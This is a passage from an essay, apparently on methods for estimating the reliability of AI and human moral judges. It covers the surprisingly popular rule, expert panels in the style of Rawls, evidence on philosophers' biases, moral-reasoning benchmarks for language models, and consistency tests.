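The scores don't directly give the administrator a judge's reliability. All 70 people who answered "wrong" get the same information score, whether they thought hard or guessed. Averaging over many questions would separate the careful judges from the guessers, but an average score of 0.3 is not a probability, so she can't put it into the weight formula. She could instead use the surprisingly popular answers as a provisional key. If the AI matches that key on 80 of 100 questions, its estimated reliability is 0.8 and its weight is 1.39. Any mistakes in the key will distort this estimate.

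*Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) develops a statistical model that avoids this two-stage procedure by inferring the correct answers and each respondent's expertise together, using verdicts and predictions on many questions. In this model, expertise affects how likely someone is to receive the evidence that points to the correct answer. The model resembles the Dawid–Skene model but also uses predictions as data.

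If the administrator wants to compare the AI with her staff, she should leave out the prediction part of the truth serum. An AI trained on thousands of opinion surveys might predict the staff's answers better than any nurse could, which would give it a higher total score even if its moral verdicts were no better than theirs.

### The experimental record

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on questions with known answers:

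| Questions | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 50 statements about US state capitals, in three separate studies | 51 MBA students, 32 Princeton students and 33 members of MIT |
| 80 true/false trivia statements | 39 online workers |
| 80 images of skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists, who each saw 60 images |
| 90 modern artworks, worth more or less than $30,000 | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students |

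Across all the studies, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. When respondents had also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors than the majority, compared with 14% fewer on trivia. For most of the trivia statements, the average prediction was close to an even split, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

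Of these cases, the artworks are the closest to a moral panel's situation. Respondents knew that expensive works are rare, so they guessed low when unsure. That was reasonable for each person, but a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by calling a work expensive once about a quarter of the professionals thought so. Members of an ethics panel may similarly all presume that established medical practice is permissible, and a majority vote would count that presumption once for each member.

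Later results are more mixed. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews them along with more than 25 methods for getting honest answers that nobody can check. Wilkening and colleagues replicated the 2017 results, but in their own new study the rule did not significantly improve on a majority vote or a confidence-weighted one. In three studies by Rutchick and colleagues, it did no better than simpler methods, though the participants were barely better than chance and so had little knowledge to combine. In a US election poll by Olsson and colleagues, however, forecasts weighted by the truth serum had the lowest error most often. Lehmann also criticises Prelec and colleagues for comparing their rule with weak alternatives, since he knows of no serious forecasting task in which anyone would use majority voting.

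Small samples make these results hard to interpret. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues where all their assumptions held, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right with a large crowd. But with 30 respondents and 50 questions, its advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only about 40% of the simulated studies. A null result from one small study is therefore weak evidence against the rule. A five-person ethics panel would be far too small to use it, because each vote shifts the result by 20 percentage points.

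Several rival methods use predictions differently. Martinie and colleagues give more weight to people whose own forecast differs more from what they think others will forecast, because such people probably know something others don't. Wilkening and colleagues found that this weighting did significantly better than the surprisingly popular rule. Palley and Soll's methods adjust an average forecast for information many people share. In their experiments with biased coins, which closely matched the methods' assumptions, the adjustment gave small but significant improvements. The improvement was smaller for grocery prices, and for college basketball games the error fell by only about 1%. Moral questions probably fit those assumptions less well than basketball games do.

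Lehmann reports that J. Wang and colleagues scored people in past forecasting datasets without asking them to predict one another's answers. They compared each person's forecasts with other people's, then discarded the lowest-scoring 90% of people. The remaining forecasts were slightly more accurate in many of the datasets. This suggests that such scores can identify skilled people before anyone knows the outcomes, at least for questions about events that eventually happen or don't.

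### When a moral minority is surprisingly large

In the hospital's survey, 35% of the staff called the practice wrong when everyone had predicted 20%. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The minority may have a better argument. Perhaps they have nursed patients who guessed the truth and had nobody to discuss it with, and their colleagues haven't thought about this.
- People may misjudge how common the view is. If staff who dislike the practice keep quiet to avoid upsetting families, everyone will underestimate their number.
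- The view may be newly fashionable. If support rose from 20% to 35% after a popular television drama about a deceived patient, predictions may not have caught up.

"Wrong" gets an information score of 0.56 in all three cases, though only the better argument gives the administrator a reason to think the practice is wrong.

She could first compare the two groups' predictions. In Prelec and colleagues' model, people who hold a view should predict more support for it than people who reject it. In the idealised Philadelphia case, people who answer no predict that 29% will say no, while people who answer yes predict 14%. If the staff who condemn withholding a diagnosis each think they are almost alone, they may predict no more support for their view than their colleagues do. That result would suggest that people are hiding their views and that the model doesn't fit. But a difference in the expected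 direction would prove little, because people often overestimate how many others agree with them.

She could learn more by randomly dividing the staff who haven't yet answered into three groups. She would show the first group the best arguments on both sides, tell the second that support for the view is growing, and give the third nothing. If the minority has an argument that others haven't considered, the first group should move towards "wrong". If fashion explains the surprise, news of growing support should have more effect than the arguments. If people have misjudged how common the view is, the news may correct their predictions without changing their verdicts. Even a large shift in the first group would show only that the arguments persuade people, which bad arguments can also do.

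Asking judges again in a few years is of limited help in telling a fashionable view from a soundly argued one, because either stops being surprisingly popular once everyone knows it is common. For example, condemnation of slavery is not surprisingly popular today, because people expect most others to share it.

The rule's answer also depends on how visible a minority is. Suppose 10% of people in a slaveholding society condemn slavery. If they mostly keep quiet and people predict on average that 5% condemn it, the rule's answer is that slavery is wrong. If they campaign so loudly that the average prediction is 15%, the answer is that slavery is permissible, although their number and arguments are the same. Using the rule would therefore give reformers a reason to hide their views.

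### Moral truth or better-informed opinion?

The method is still worth trying on moral questions. Prelec and colleagues intend it for questions that nobody can check, including legal disputes and judgments of artistic merit, and it needs no record of past performance. It also partly avoids Cholbi's credentials problem, because nobody has to recognise the moral experts in advance. People who have noticed a consideration that others missed, and who understand why the others missed it, will take this into account when predicting what the others will say. Moral reformers often understand the conventional view well, since many of them used to hold it.

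The case against this method is that its proof relies on an assumption that may be false for moral questions. The argument works for Philadelphia because people's answers depend on the facts. If Philadelphia had been the capital, more people would have learned that it was. For a moral question, the proof assumes that more people would call the practice wrong if it were wrong than if it were permissible. Realists who think that people can reason their way to moral truth will accept this, because sound arguments should be easier to find for true conclusions. But if evolution and upbringing would have given people the same verdicts whatever the moral truth, as Street's argument suggests, then a and c in the formula are equal, and any surprise must have some other cause, such as a hidden minority or a new fashion.

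The assumption of shared starting beliefs is also doubtful. Everyone who learns the fact about Harrisburg agrees on what it implies. But a utilitarian and a Kantian can have all the same evidence about a patient and still disagree about whether her peace of mind could justify deceiving her. If the Kantian view turns out to be more common than people predicted, the utilitarian learns something about what her colleagues believe, but she may not learn anything about whether the deception is justified.

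The method is therefore better at finding what better-informed people think than at finding moral truth. It could help where a dispute depends on facts that only some judges know, such as how patients react when they discover that their family lied. Using it there would bring the hospital closer to the standard of ideal reflection. A developer could also make a testable claim, for instance that its AI matches the staff's surprisingly popular answers more often than the ethics panel does.

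Experimental philosophers, who survey people's reactions to philosophical cases, have tried the truth serum for a different purpose. They can't pay participants for correct answers when those answers are in dispute, so Philipp Schoenegger proposed paying them by their truth serum scores instead. In his randomised trial, which Lehmann describes, one group got a flat payment and the other was told that honest answers would score better. The groups' responses differed significantly on four of seven philosophical questions, but not on those about torture and moral responsibility. A follow-up by Schoenegger and Verheyen, with different questions, found no effect.

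The trial can't establish whether the serum finds correct answers, because nobody knew them. It also can't establish that the scoring made people more honest. Participants heard only that honesty would pay, not how the scores worked, so the instructions alone could have produced any effect. Lehmann calls giving only this assurance the "intimidation method". He also points out that most methods like the serum assume that people receive imperfect evidence about a shared, observable truth, and that it is unclear whether this holds in philosophy.

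### Predictions calculated from AI models' answers

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) adapted the surprisingly popular rule to AI models. They calculate the models' predictions of one another's answers from how often those answers coincide over many questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. If model B has answered "yes" on 80% of the questions where model A did, then A's "yes" on a new question counts as an 80% prediction that B will say "yes" too.

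The original rule can fail here because it assumes that all judges are equally likely to receive good evidence, while AI models can differ greatly in ability. Ai and colleagues give an example with four models, two that are always right and two that flip coins. On a quarter of yes/no questions, both coin flippers choose the wrong answer and the vote is tied two to two. The two good models always agree, so each one's vote strongly predicts the other's, while the coin flippers' votes predict nothing. The correct answer is therefore expected to get 2.33 votes and the wrong one 1.67, but each gets 2. This makes the wrong answer surprisingly popular, because the rule discounts the good models' votes for being predictable. The rule is right 75% of the time overall, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

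Their alternative, inverse surprising popularity, replaces each prediction with the one that the model's opposite answer would have implied. With more than two options, it averages the predictions implied by the answers that the model didn't give. In the tied case, the correct answer is now expected to get 1.67 votes and gets 2, so it wins. Ai and colleagues prove that, if the models err independently and none is worse than chance, the correct answer's expected margin under their rule is at least as large as under majority voting, which in turn gives a margin at least as large as the original rule does. But a larger expected margin doesn't guarantee more correct answers. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, the original rule beat majority voting for 15 of the 16 groups of models they tested.

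They also estimate each model's accuracy without an answer key, in two ways. One looks for the accuracies that best explain how often the models agree, which extends the three-judge calculation to more judges and more options. The other uses the inverse rule's answers as a provisional key and counts how often each model matches them. With K options and an estimated accuracy of p, a model then gets this weight:

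weight = ln((K − 1) × p / (1 − p))

For two options, this is the weight formula that the administrator already uses.

Ai and colleagues tested these methods on three datasets. UltraFeedback contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the models had to pick the better one. MMLU is a large set of four-option exam questions. The third dataset came from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, and the models had to predict whether pregnant women and new mothers would listen to its next health message. The table gives the accuracy of different ways of combining answers from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

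| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse rule | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| Estimated weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

Both ways of estimating accuracy gave the same results to one decimal place. The gains over majority voting were small, between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. They were often larger for groups that included weaker models, where weighting the models unequally could help more. On MMLU, the best single model still beat every combination, though nobody could have identified it with certainty without the answers.

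None of these datasets tests moral judgment. The method calculates its predictions from the models' agreement, so the predictions add no information about what each model knows of the others. To use the method for moral questions, the hospital would still have to assume that every model does at least as well as chance on them. Shared errors would also remain a problem. Ai and colleagues separately examined 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of them, and estimated weights raised this to only 24.8%.

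## Comparing judges with the considered views of experts

So far the administrator has treated all verdicts alike, however long the judge thought about the case. She could instead ask a panel of experts for their considered judgments, meaning verdicts given with good information and time to reflect, and then score other judges by how often they reach the panel's verdict. This score measures reliability relative to that particular panel, and it is evidence about moral truth only if the panel itself judges well.

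### Rawls's competent judges

The idea goes back to John Rawls, who proposed in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) that moral principles be tested against the verdicts of "competent moral judges". These are people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when they hear new ones, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They can also imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own.

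Rawls defines competent judges by these traits and never by their verdicts. If competent judges were defined as people who accept certain principles, their acceptance would be no evidence for those principles. The administrator has the same reason not to recruit panellists for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI.

A competent judge's verdict counts as considered only if the judge doesn't stand to gain from the decision or face punishment for it, has looked carefully into the facts, and has given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. Fear, self-interest and ignorance cause mistakes in every kind of inquiry, so if people have any ability to tell right from wrong, removing these obstacles should help them use it. For example, a nurse asked in the corridor whether a patient should be told her diagnosis may be worried about a complaint from the family, and may not know that the patient has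 twice asked what is wrong with her.

Two of Rawls's other conditions would exclude most of the cases that reach an ethics panel. He prefers cases that are not especially difficult, and he requires competent judges to have agreed about similar ones. If a third of the judges say yes, a third say no and a third don't know, none of their verdicts counts. This is sensible for someone collecting data to build principles from, but the administrator needs help with the contested cases, so she has to keep these verdicts and record how the panel split.

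Rawls thought considered judgments could be mistaken. If a well-supported principle conflicts with some of them, and competent people decide on reflection that the principle is right, those judgments should give way. Adjusting judgments and principles to each other became known as reflective equilibrium. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the first step is to make sure the judgments are considered, since what people happen to believe may reflect accidents of personality and history.

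### Can anyone calibrate an expert?

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, objects that nobody can test moral intuitions the way scientists test instruments. When critics asked whether the mountains Galileo saw on the moon were artefacts of his telescope, the right response was to point the telescope at something of known size and shape. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, explains why Cummins thinks philosophers have no equivalent test. The intuitions being tested can't supply the answer key, and neither can experts' intuitions, which nobody has calibrated either. Cases on which everyone already agrees are useless, because everyone would pass. A complete theory of the subject could supply a key, but anyone who had one would no longer need intuitions.

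Irikefe replies, much as Sliwa did about moral advice, that this standard would also disqualify eyesight, since eye specialists test other people's vision with their own. He prefers a weaker standard, which Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues call extrapolative calibration. On this standard, people check an instrument on part of its range, then use an account of how it works to justify trusting it on the rest. For moral intuitions, the checked part could be everyday verdicts, such as that a particular act was cruel. Irikefe argues that people use the same ability when they judge philosophers' cases, provided the cases could easily happen in the world as it is. Weinberg and colleagues accept that this calibration is possible but doubt that philosophers can carry it out yet.

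The comparison with eyesight shows that Cummins asks for too much, but it doesn't show that moral intuitions pass the weaker test. The hospital's case could easily happen, and does, but it is hard because two everyday verdicts, that deceiving people is wrong and that comforting the dying is kind, support opposite answers. A person could be reliable about each verdict and still be bad at deciding which matters more.

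Cummins's point about agreed cases is also weaker when one of the judges is an AI. People may all pass a test made up of such cases, but nobody knows in advance whether a new system will. Failing would be strong evidence against the system's reliability, though passing would be little evidence of how it handles contested cases.

### Running the panel

A fair version of the test might go as follows:

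1. Choose the panellists for their knowledge, experience and impartiality, before anyone has seen the verdicts under test.
2. Give each of them the same cases, and collect their first answers separately.
3. Provide the relevant facts, such as studies of how patients react to bad news, and let both sides state their case.
4. Have the panellists discuss the reasons without revealing how anyone voted.
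5. Collect their final answers in private.
6. Record how many gave each answer as well as which answer won.
7. Score each panellist against the others, and score the AI in the same way.

The first step, choosing the panel, can depend on which moral theory one accepts. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, a utilitarian and a Kantian will choose different panels, and each will have to defend their theory before they can defend their choice. Selecting people by Rawls's traits avoids this problem, but many people who have never studied ethics would qualify. If both sides of the dispute can agree on a pool of candidates, the hospital could draw names from it at random.

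Steps 2 and 5 guard against panellists copying one another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a dataset in which three experts rated summaries of news articles twice, the second time after seeing one another's scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They may have been correcting careless mistakes or giving in to the majority, and the final ratings alone can't show which. An administrator who has kept the first answers can at least see who changed their scores and ask them why.

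Step 7 matters because disagreement among the experts limits how high any judge can score. Suppose five experts give final verdicts on 100 cases, and the administrator scores a judge by the share of experts who agree with it, averaged over the cases. The table compares the score of a judge who always sides with the majority to that of the average expert, who is scored against the other four.

| Panel's split | Number of cases | Judge who always sides with the majority | Average panellist |
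|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 to 2 | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| All cases | 100 | 88% | 80% |

No judge can score above 88%. An AI that scores 80% agrees with the experts as often as they agree with one another, so it would be unfair to call the other 20% its error rate. If it scores 85%, its developer could truthfully say that it beats the average expert, but this only means that its verdicts are closer to the panel's majority view. A system with no moral insight could also score 85% if it had learned to predict what the majority would say.

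The administrator could remove the ceiling by treating the majority verdict as the answer key, but she would then mark judges wrong on 20 cases for agreeing with two of the five experts.

### Do philosophers judge better?

Professional philosophers are obvious candidates for the panel. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, but the outcomes were the same.

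Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32% when it was about people saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. If one option is right and the other wrong, the philosophers averaged at most 56% correct across the two wordings. However, both programmes save 200 people on average, so perhaps both are acceptable and the wording only affected which one the philosophers chose.

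The order of the questions also affected the answers. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: switching it to a track where it would kill one person, or pushing someone into its path. When the switch case came first, 24% of all participants rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when the push came first. The philosophers were no less affected than the others. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, some of whom saw a trapdoor in place of the push, the figures were 26% and 56%. That shift was larger than for the other philosophers, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

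Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to reflect, to consider other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first boxcar case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds, but the order effects were no smaller. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had held stable opinions about them beforehand, did no better. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order affects moral philosophers' judgments. But one result from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study did not hold up in their later one. In 2012, the share of philosophers who endorsed the general principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing as a side effect was 46% or 62%, depending on the order of the cases. In the later study, the shares were 59% and 62%.

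This is strong evidence against relying on philosophers' first reactions. It is much weaker evidence against a panel, because the study didn't collect judgments in the way Rawls had in mind. Participants spent 98 seconds alone with a questionnaire, with no new facts and nobody to argue with, and Rawls would have excluded the cases as hypothetical. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, or support from other people, might reduce bias more effectively, but they didn't test either. In the meantime, the administrator can give each wording and each order to half of the panel, so that these effects don't push everyone in the same direction.

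The best argument for expecting philosophers to do better is that they have more chances to correct a careless first reaction. Lohmar imagines an average person who gets a philosopher's advantages one at a time, first plenty of time to think about a question, then access to everything others have written about it, and finally criticism from colleagues who know the subject equally well. He accepts that philosophers have biases too, but thinks it unlikely that they have special ones strong enough to cancel these gains. Confirmation bias may affect their private thinking, for instance, but their colleagues are eager to find fault.

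There is some evidence that philosophers are better than other people at some kinds of reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers and others did. But they also cite a study in which intelligence analysts, who weigh evidence for a living, showed larger framing effects than college students. Tobia et al. argue that anyone who defends philosophers' moral intuitions must show that these intuitions differ from other people's and are less susceptible to irrelevant factors. In their experiments, philosophers' verdicts depended about as much as other people's on whether they were judging their own action or someone else's, though the two groups were biased in opposite directions.

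Experts therefore seem more useful for checking facts and arguments than for their instincts. But a skilled arguer who starts from a mistaken moral premise may only learn to defend it better.

### AI on tidy cases and messy ones

Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with lay people and, in a second experiment, with professional philosophers. The models and people had to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, say how much each mattered and why, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 online raters compared pairs of answers in each experiment.

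The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections, which leave out most irrelevant detail. None of the models did significantly worse than the lay people at any of the five tasks, and several did better. GPT-4o was best at picking out the relevant features. In the statistical model fitted to the ratings, its answer had about a 58% chance of beating a lay person's.

The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant ones and avoided loaded words such as "steal" as far as possible. Three of the six models were now worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with about a 41% chance of beating the human answer. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than lay people at identifying what further information was needed. The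 philosophers did not differ significantly from lay people on any task.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that tests with tidy cases may greatly overestimate models' moral competence. That is plausible, but noise wasn't the only difference between the experiments. The models might have seen the published cases in training, and the second experiment also had new lay respondents and mostly British raters, while most of the first group lived in North America. The human answers were not typical either, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. For the models, they used the first answer. Since the raters were lay people, the results reflect perceived quality, and the raters may have missed what was good about the philosophers' answers.

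Developers have since replaced all six models, but the lesson about test design still applies. A test that summarizes the dilemma for the AI doesn't measure whether it can find the relevant details itself, which was the hardest part for some of the models. The patient's hospital file, for example, might contain forty pages of medication records and one line noting that she asked a nurse whether she was dying.

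### Experts as authors of the marking scheme

MoReBench uses experts differently, to write criteria for grading a model's moral reasoning. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, 83% of them from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. For each of 1,000 scenarios, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria have weights from +3 for a critically important consideration to −3 for a critically damaging mistake. An AI grader checks which criteria a model's reasoning meets. When two human experts graded the same responses, they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI grader's agreement with the human grades was good but far from perfect.

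On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about weighing conflicting considerations logically. Part of this gap may come from the criteria, because a model can avoid giving harmful advice by saying very little. Scores on logic ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for a version of Qwen3, both 2025 models. Smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues suspect that this is because the smaller models write out more of their steps, and they also report a version of the score that corrects for length.

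MoReBench scores correlated only weakly, from −0.245 to 0.216, with scores on four other benchmarks, which cover user preferences, general reasoning, mathematics and coding. With only 14 models, these estimates are imprecise, and a true correlation above 0.6 would be compatible with the highest of them. It is therefore too early to say that skill at mathematics is unrelated to skill at moral reasoning.

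Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. This balance is desirable in a test of reasoning, but it means that the AI and the ethics panel could get equal scores while giving opposite answers about the diagnosis. The administrator can use the score to check whether a judge has overlooked something that experts think important. It doesn't estimate how often the judge's verdicts are right, so she can't use it as p in the weight formula.

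### One AI judge, two panels

Whether an AI looks reliable can depend on which panel it is compared with. Narayanan studied a dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an AI model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries. Across the four qualities, its ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

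Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the others', so they weren't answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the AI's ratings did. Narayanan also tested smaller models from the same family. From the smallest model to Qwen2.5-32B, which is 64 times larger, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd hardly changed. Each panel was consistent, but the two were apparently responding to different things. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article and showed no clear sign of depending on which system had written the summary, while the experts' ratings did depend on the system.

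Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and the cause of the split is unknown. The two groups also worked under different conditions, since only the experts saw one another's scores. The texts they judged were summaries, not moral dilemmas. Still, if an AI can seem fairly accurate or nearly useless at judging the same texts, depending on which group it is compared with, a developer who reports that its system "agrees with human moral judgment" needs to specify which humans it agrees with.

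The same data show why people and AI should face the same test. On relevance, the AI's correlation with the experts was 0.59, about the same as a single expert's average correlation with the other two. On consistency, the AI scored 0.61, but a single expert scored 0.93. So although the AI's two scores were similar, it matched a human expert on relevance and fell far short of one on consistency.

### When a judge sees further than the panel

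In 1961, about 90% of the American physicians who answered Donald Oken's survey preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. When Dennis Novack and colleagues used the same questionnaire in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell patients. A judge who always favoured telling would have agreed with about a tenth of the first group and nearly all of the second.

The main limit of scoring judges against experts is that a judge who copies all the panel's mistakes will outscore one who is never wrong. The woman who rated advisers by how often they agreed with her had the same problem. Adding experts with the same training doesn't help, and careful discussion helps only if someone raises the consideration that the others have missed.

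The administrator can partly avoid this problem by scoring early answers against later ones. She would record the AI's verdicts before the panel meets, keep them from the panellists, and compare them with the panel's final verdicts. Suppose the panel's majority verdict changes on 12 of 100 cases after discussion, so its first answers match its final ones on 88. If the AI's verdicts match the final ones on 94, the AI predicted the panel's considered view better than the panel's own first answers did. A developer could claim in advance that its AI will do this, and the result could refute the claim.

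Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried something similar with factual questions. They wanted to train AI systems to predict slow judgments from quick ones, because slow judgments are expensive to collect. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on whether political statements were true, or on comparisons such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Each person could give a first answer within 15 or 30 seconds and then revise it over the next few minutes. The slow answers were more accurate, but by less than expected, and the differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea.

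On moral questions, the administrator would also lack the fact-checkers who showed that the slower answers were better. If discussion makes a panel more timid or more extreme, an AI will get credit for predicting that change. Discussion also might not have changed the view of a panel of physicians in 1961, even after a week.

She could therefore also show the panel the AI's reasons and see whether the experts change their minds. They might do so only because the AI is persuasive. To test for this, she could have it write an equally polished case for the opposite verdict, and assign the two cases at random to experts who haven't yet discussed the question. If both cases persuade about the same number of people, the experts are probably responding to the writing rather than the reasons. If only one does, that is better evidence that the reasons matter, though the AI may have argued harder for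 the side it was trained to favour.

Rawls suggests a stricter check. When a principle leads people to give up a considered judgment, he would like to find out what was wrong with it, such as a factual mistake or a bias that they now admit. The administrator could count a change of mind as a correction only if the expert names such an error and a colleague who hasn't read the AI's argument confirms it. For example, an expert might realise she had assumed without evidence that patients who learn the truth lose the will to live. But another expert might come to think that a patient's right to know matters more than he had believed, even though he had made no factual mistake and had no bias to admit. The check would not count his change of mind as a correction, even if the AI had shown him something the whole panel had missed.

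## Testing judgments for consistency

Suppose the administrator describes the same family to the AI twice, changing only the patient's name from Mrs Lee to Mrs Cole and the day the family writes from Monday to Thursday. The AI answers that withholding the diagnosis is wrong in the first case and permissible in the second. The administrator doesn't need a panel, or any view about deception, to know that one of these answers is mistaken. This is an invariance test, which checks whether a verdict stays the same when only morally irrelevant details change.

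### How much error a reversal proves

If the AI judges 100 such pairs and reverses itself on 30 of them, each of those 30 pairs contains one wrong answer. At least 30 of its 200 answers are therefore wrong, or 15%, so its reliability on these questions is at most 85%. For yes/no questions and a reversal rate of d, the limits are:

d/2 ≤ reliability ≤ 1 − d/2

The lower limit holds because each reversed pair also contains one right answer, so a judge who reversed every time would be right exactly half the time.

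A reversal rate above 20% refutes a developer's claim that its AI is right on at least 90% of these questions. In the hospital, a ceiling of 85% lowers the AI's weight from 2.20 to at most 1.73, so five unanimous panel members, with a total weight of 2.03, would now outweigh it. If the pairs are a sample, the ceiling is an estimate. With 30 reversals in 100 pairs, the true reversal rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%, which puts the ceiling between about 80% and 90%.

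The argument assumes that each question has one correct answer, and that this answer is the same in both versions. If two courses of action are equally good, a judge can recommend one on Monday and the other on Thursday without making a mistake. The argument doesn't depend on who is right, or on whether judges err independently. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu similarly uses contradictions between people as evidence that moral error is widespread.

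If a judge is perfectly consistent, d is zero and the formula allows any reliability from 0 to 100%. A slaveholder might approve of whipping under every phrasing of the question and be wrong every time. A chatbot that called everything permissible would never fail an invariance test. If one judge reverses on 30% of pairs and another on none, the first is right between 15% and 85% of the time and the second could be right any share of the time, so the test alone can't show which is more reliable.

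### Six kinds of test

| Test | Example | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | Ask about the same family ten times | Nothing relevant has changed in between |
| Rewording | Ask whether withholding is wrong, then whether it is permissible | The two questions have opposite answers |
| Order | Put this case before or after one about a placebo | The right answer doesn't depend on what the judge read first |
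| Irrelevant details | Change the patient's name | The detail has no moral weight |
| Logical relations | Ask about two premises and a conclusion | The conclusion follows from the premises |
| Principles against cases | Ask whether lying to patients is always wrong, then ask about this lie | The principle covers the case |

The consistency test that assumes the least is asking the same question repeatedly. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests to GPT-4o for advice on whether to pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people towards one. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and otherwise avoided the question or declined. If there is a correct answer, at most 57% of its yes-or-no answers were right. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, said yes 99.2% of the time, so it was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Repetition is harder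 to interpret with people, who may remember their first answer or think further. If a nurse changes her answer after a month, one of her two answers was wrong, but it may have been the first, which she has since corrected.

Hardly anyone would argue that a moral judgment should depend on the order in which cases are presented or on the names of the options. Yet Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects in philosophers, and Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Tests that reword the question need more care, because a person who answers no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may just be neutral.

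When testers change the details of a case, they can easily end up taking sides on which details matter morally. Suppose an AI accepts withholding a diagnosis from a patient when the family comes from a culture in which relatives normally hear bad news first, and rejects it otherwise. Someone who thinks patients have the same right to know everywhere will count this as a reversal, while someone who thinks the patient's own expectations matter will say that the AI noticed a relevant difference.

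The trolley problem raises the same difficulty. In 1,000 requests, GPT-4o never approved of pushing a man off a footbridge when that was the only way to save five people. A strict utilitarian thinks this case needs the same verdict as diverting the trolley toward one person, because both involve one death in place of five. Many other people think that using a man's body to stop a trolley is worse than diverting it. Garcia and colleagues write that language models can deviate from utilitarian standards depending on how a scenario is framed. Such a deviation is an error only if utilitarianism is correct, so a test that assumes the two cases are equivalent measures agreement with utilitarians.

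Logical relations allow more varied tests. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such tests for systems whose answers people can't grade, including systems that outperform every person. The tester looks for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. For example, anyone who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

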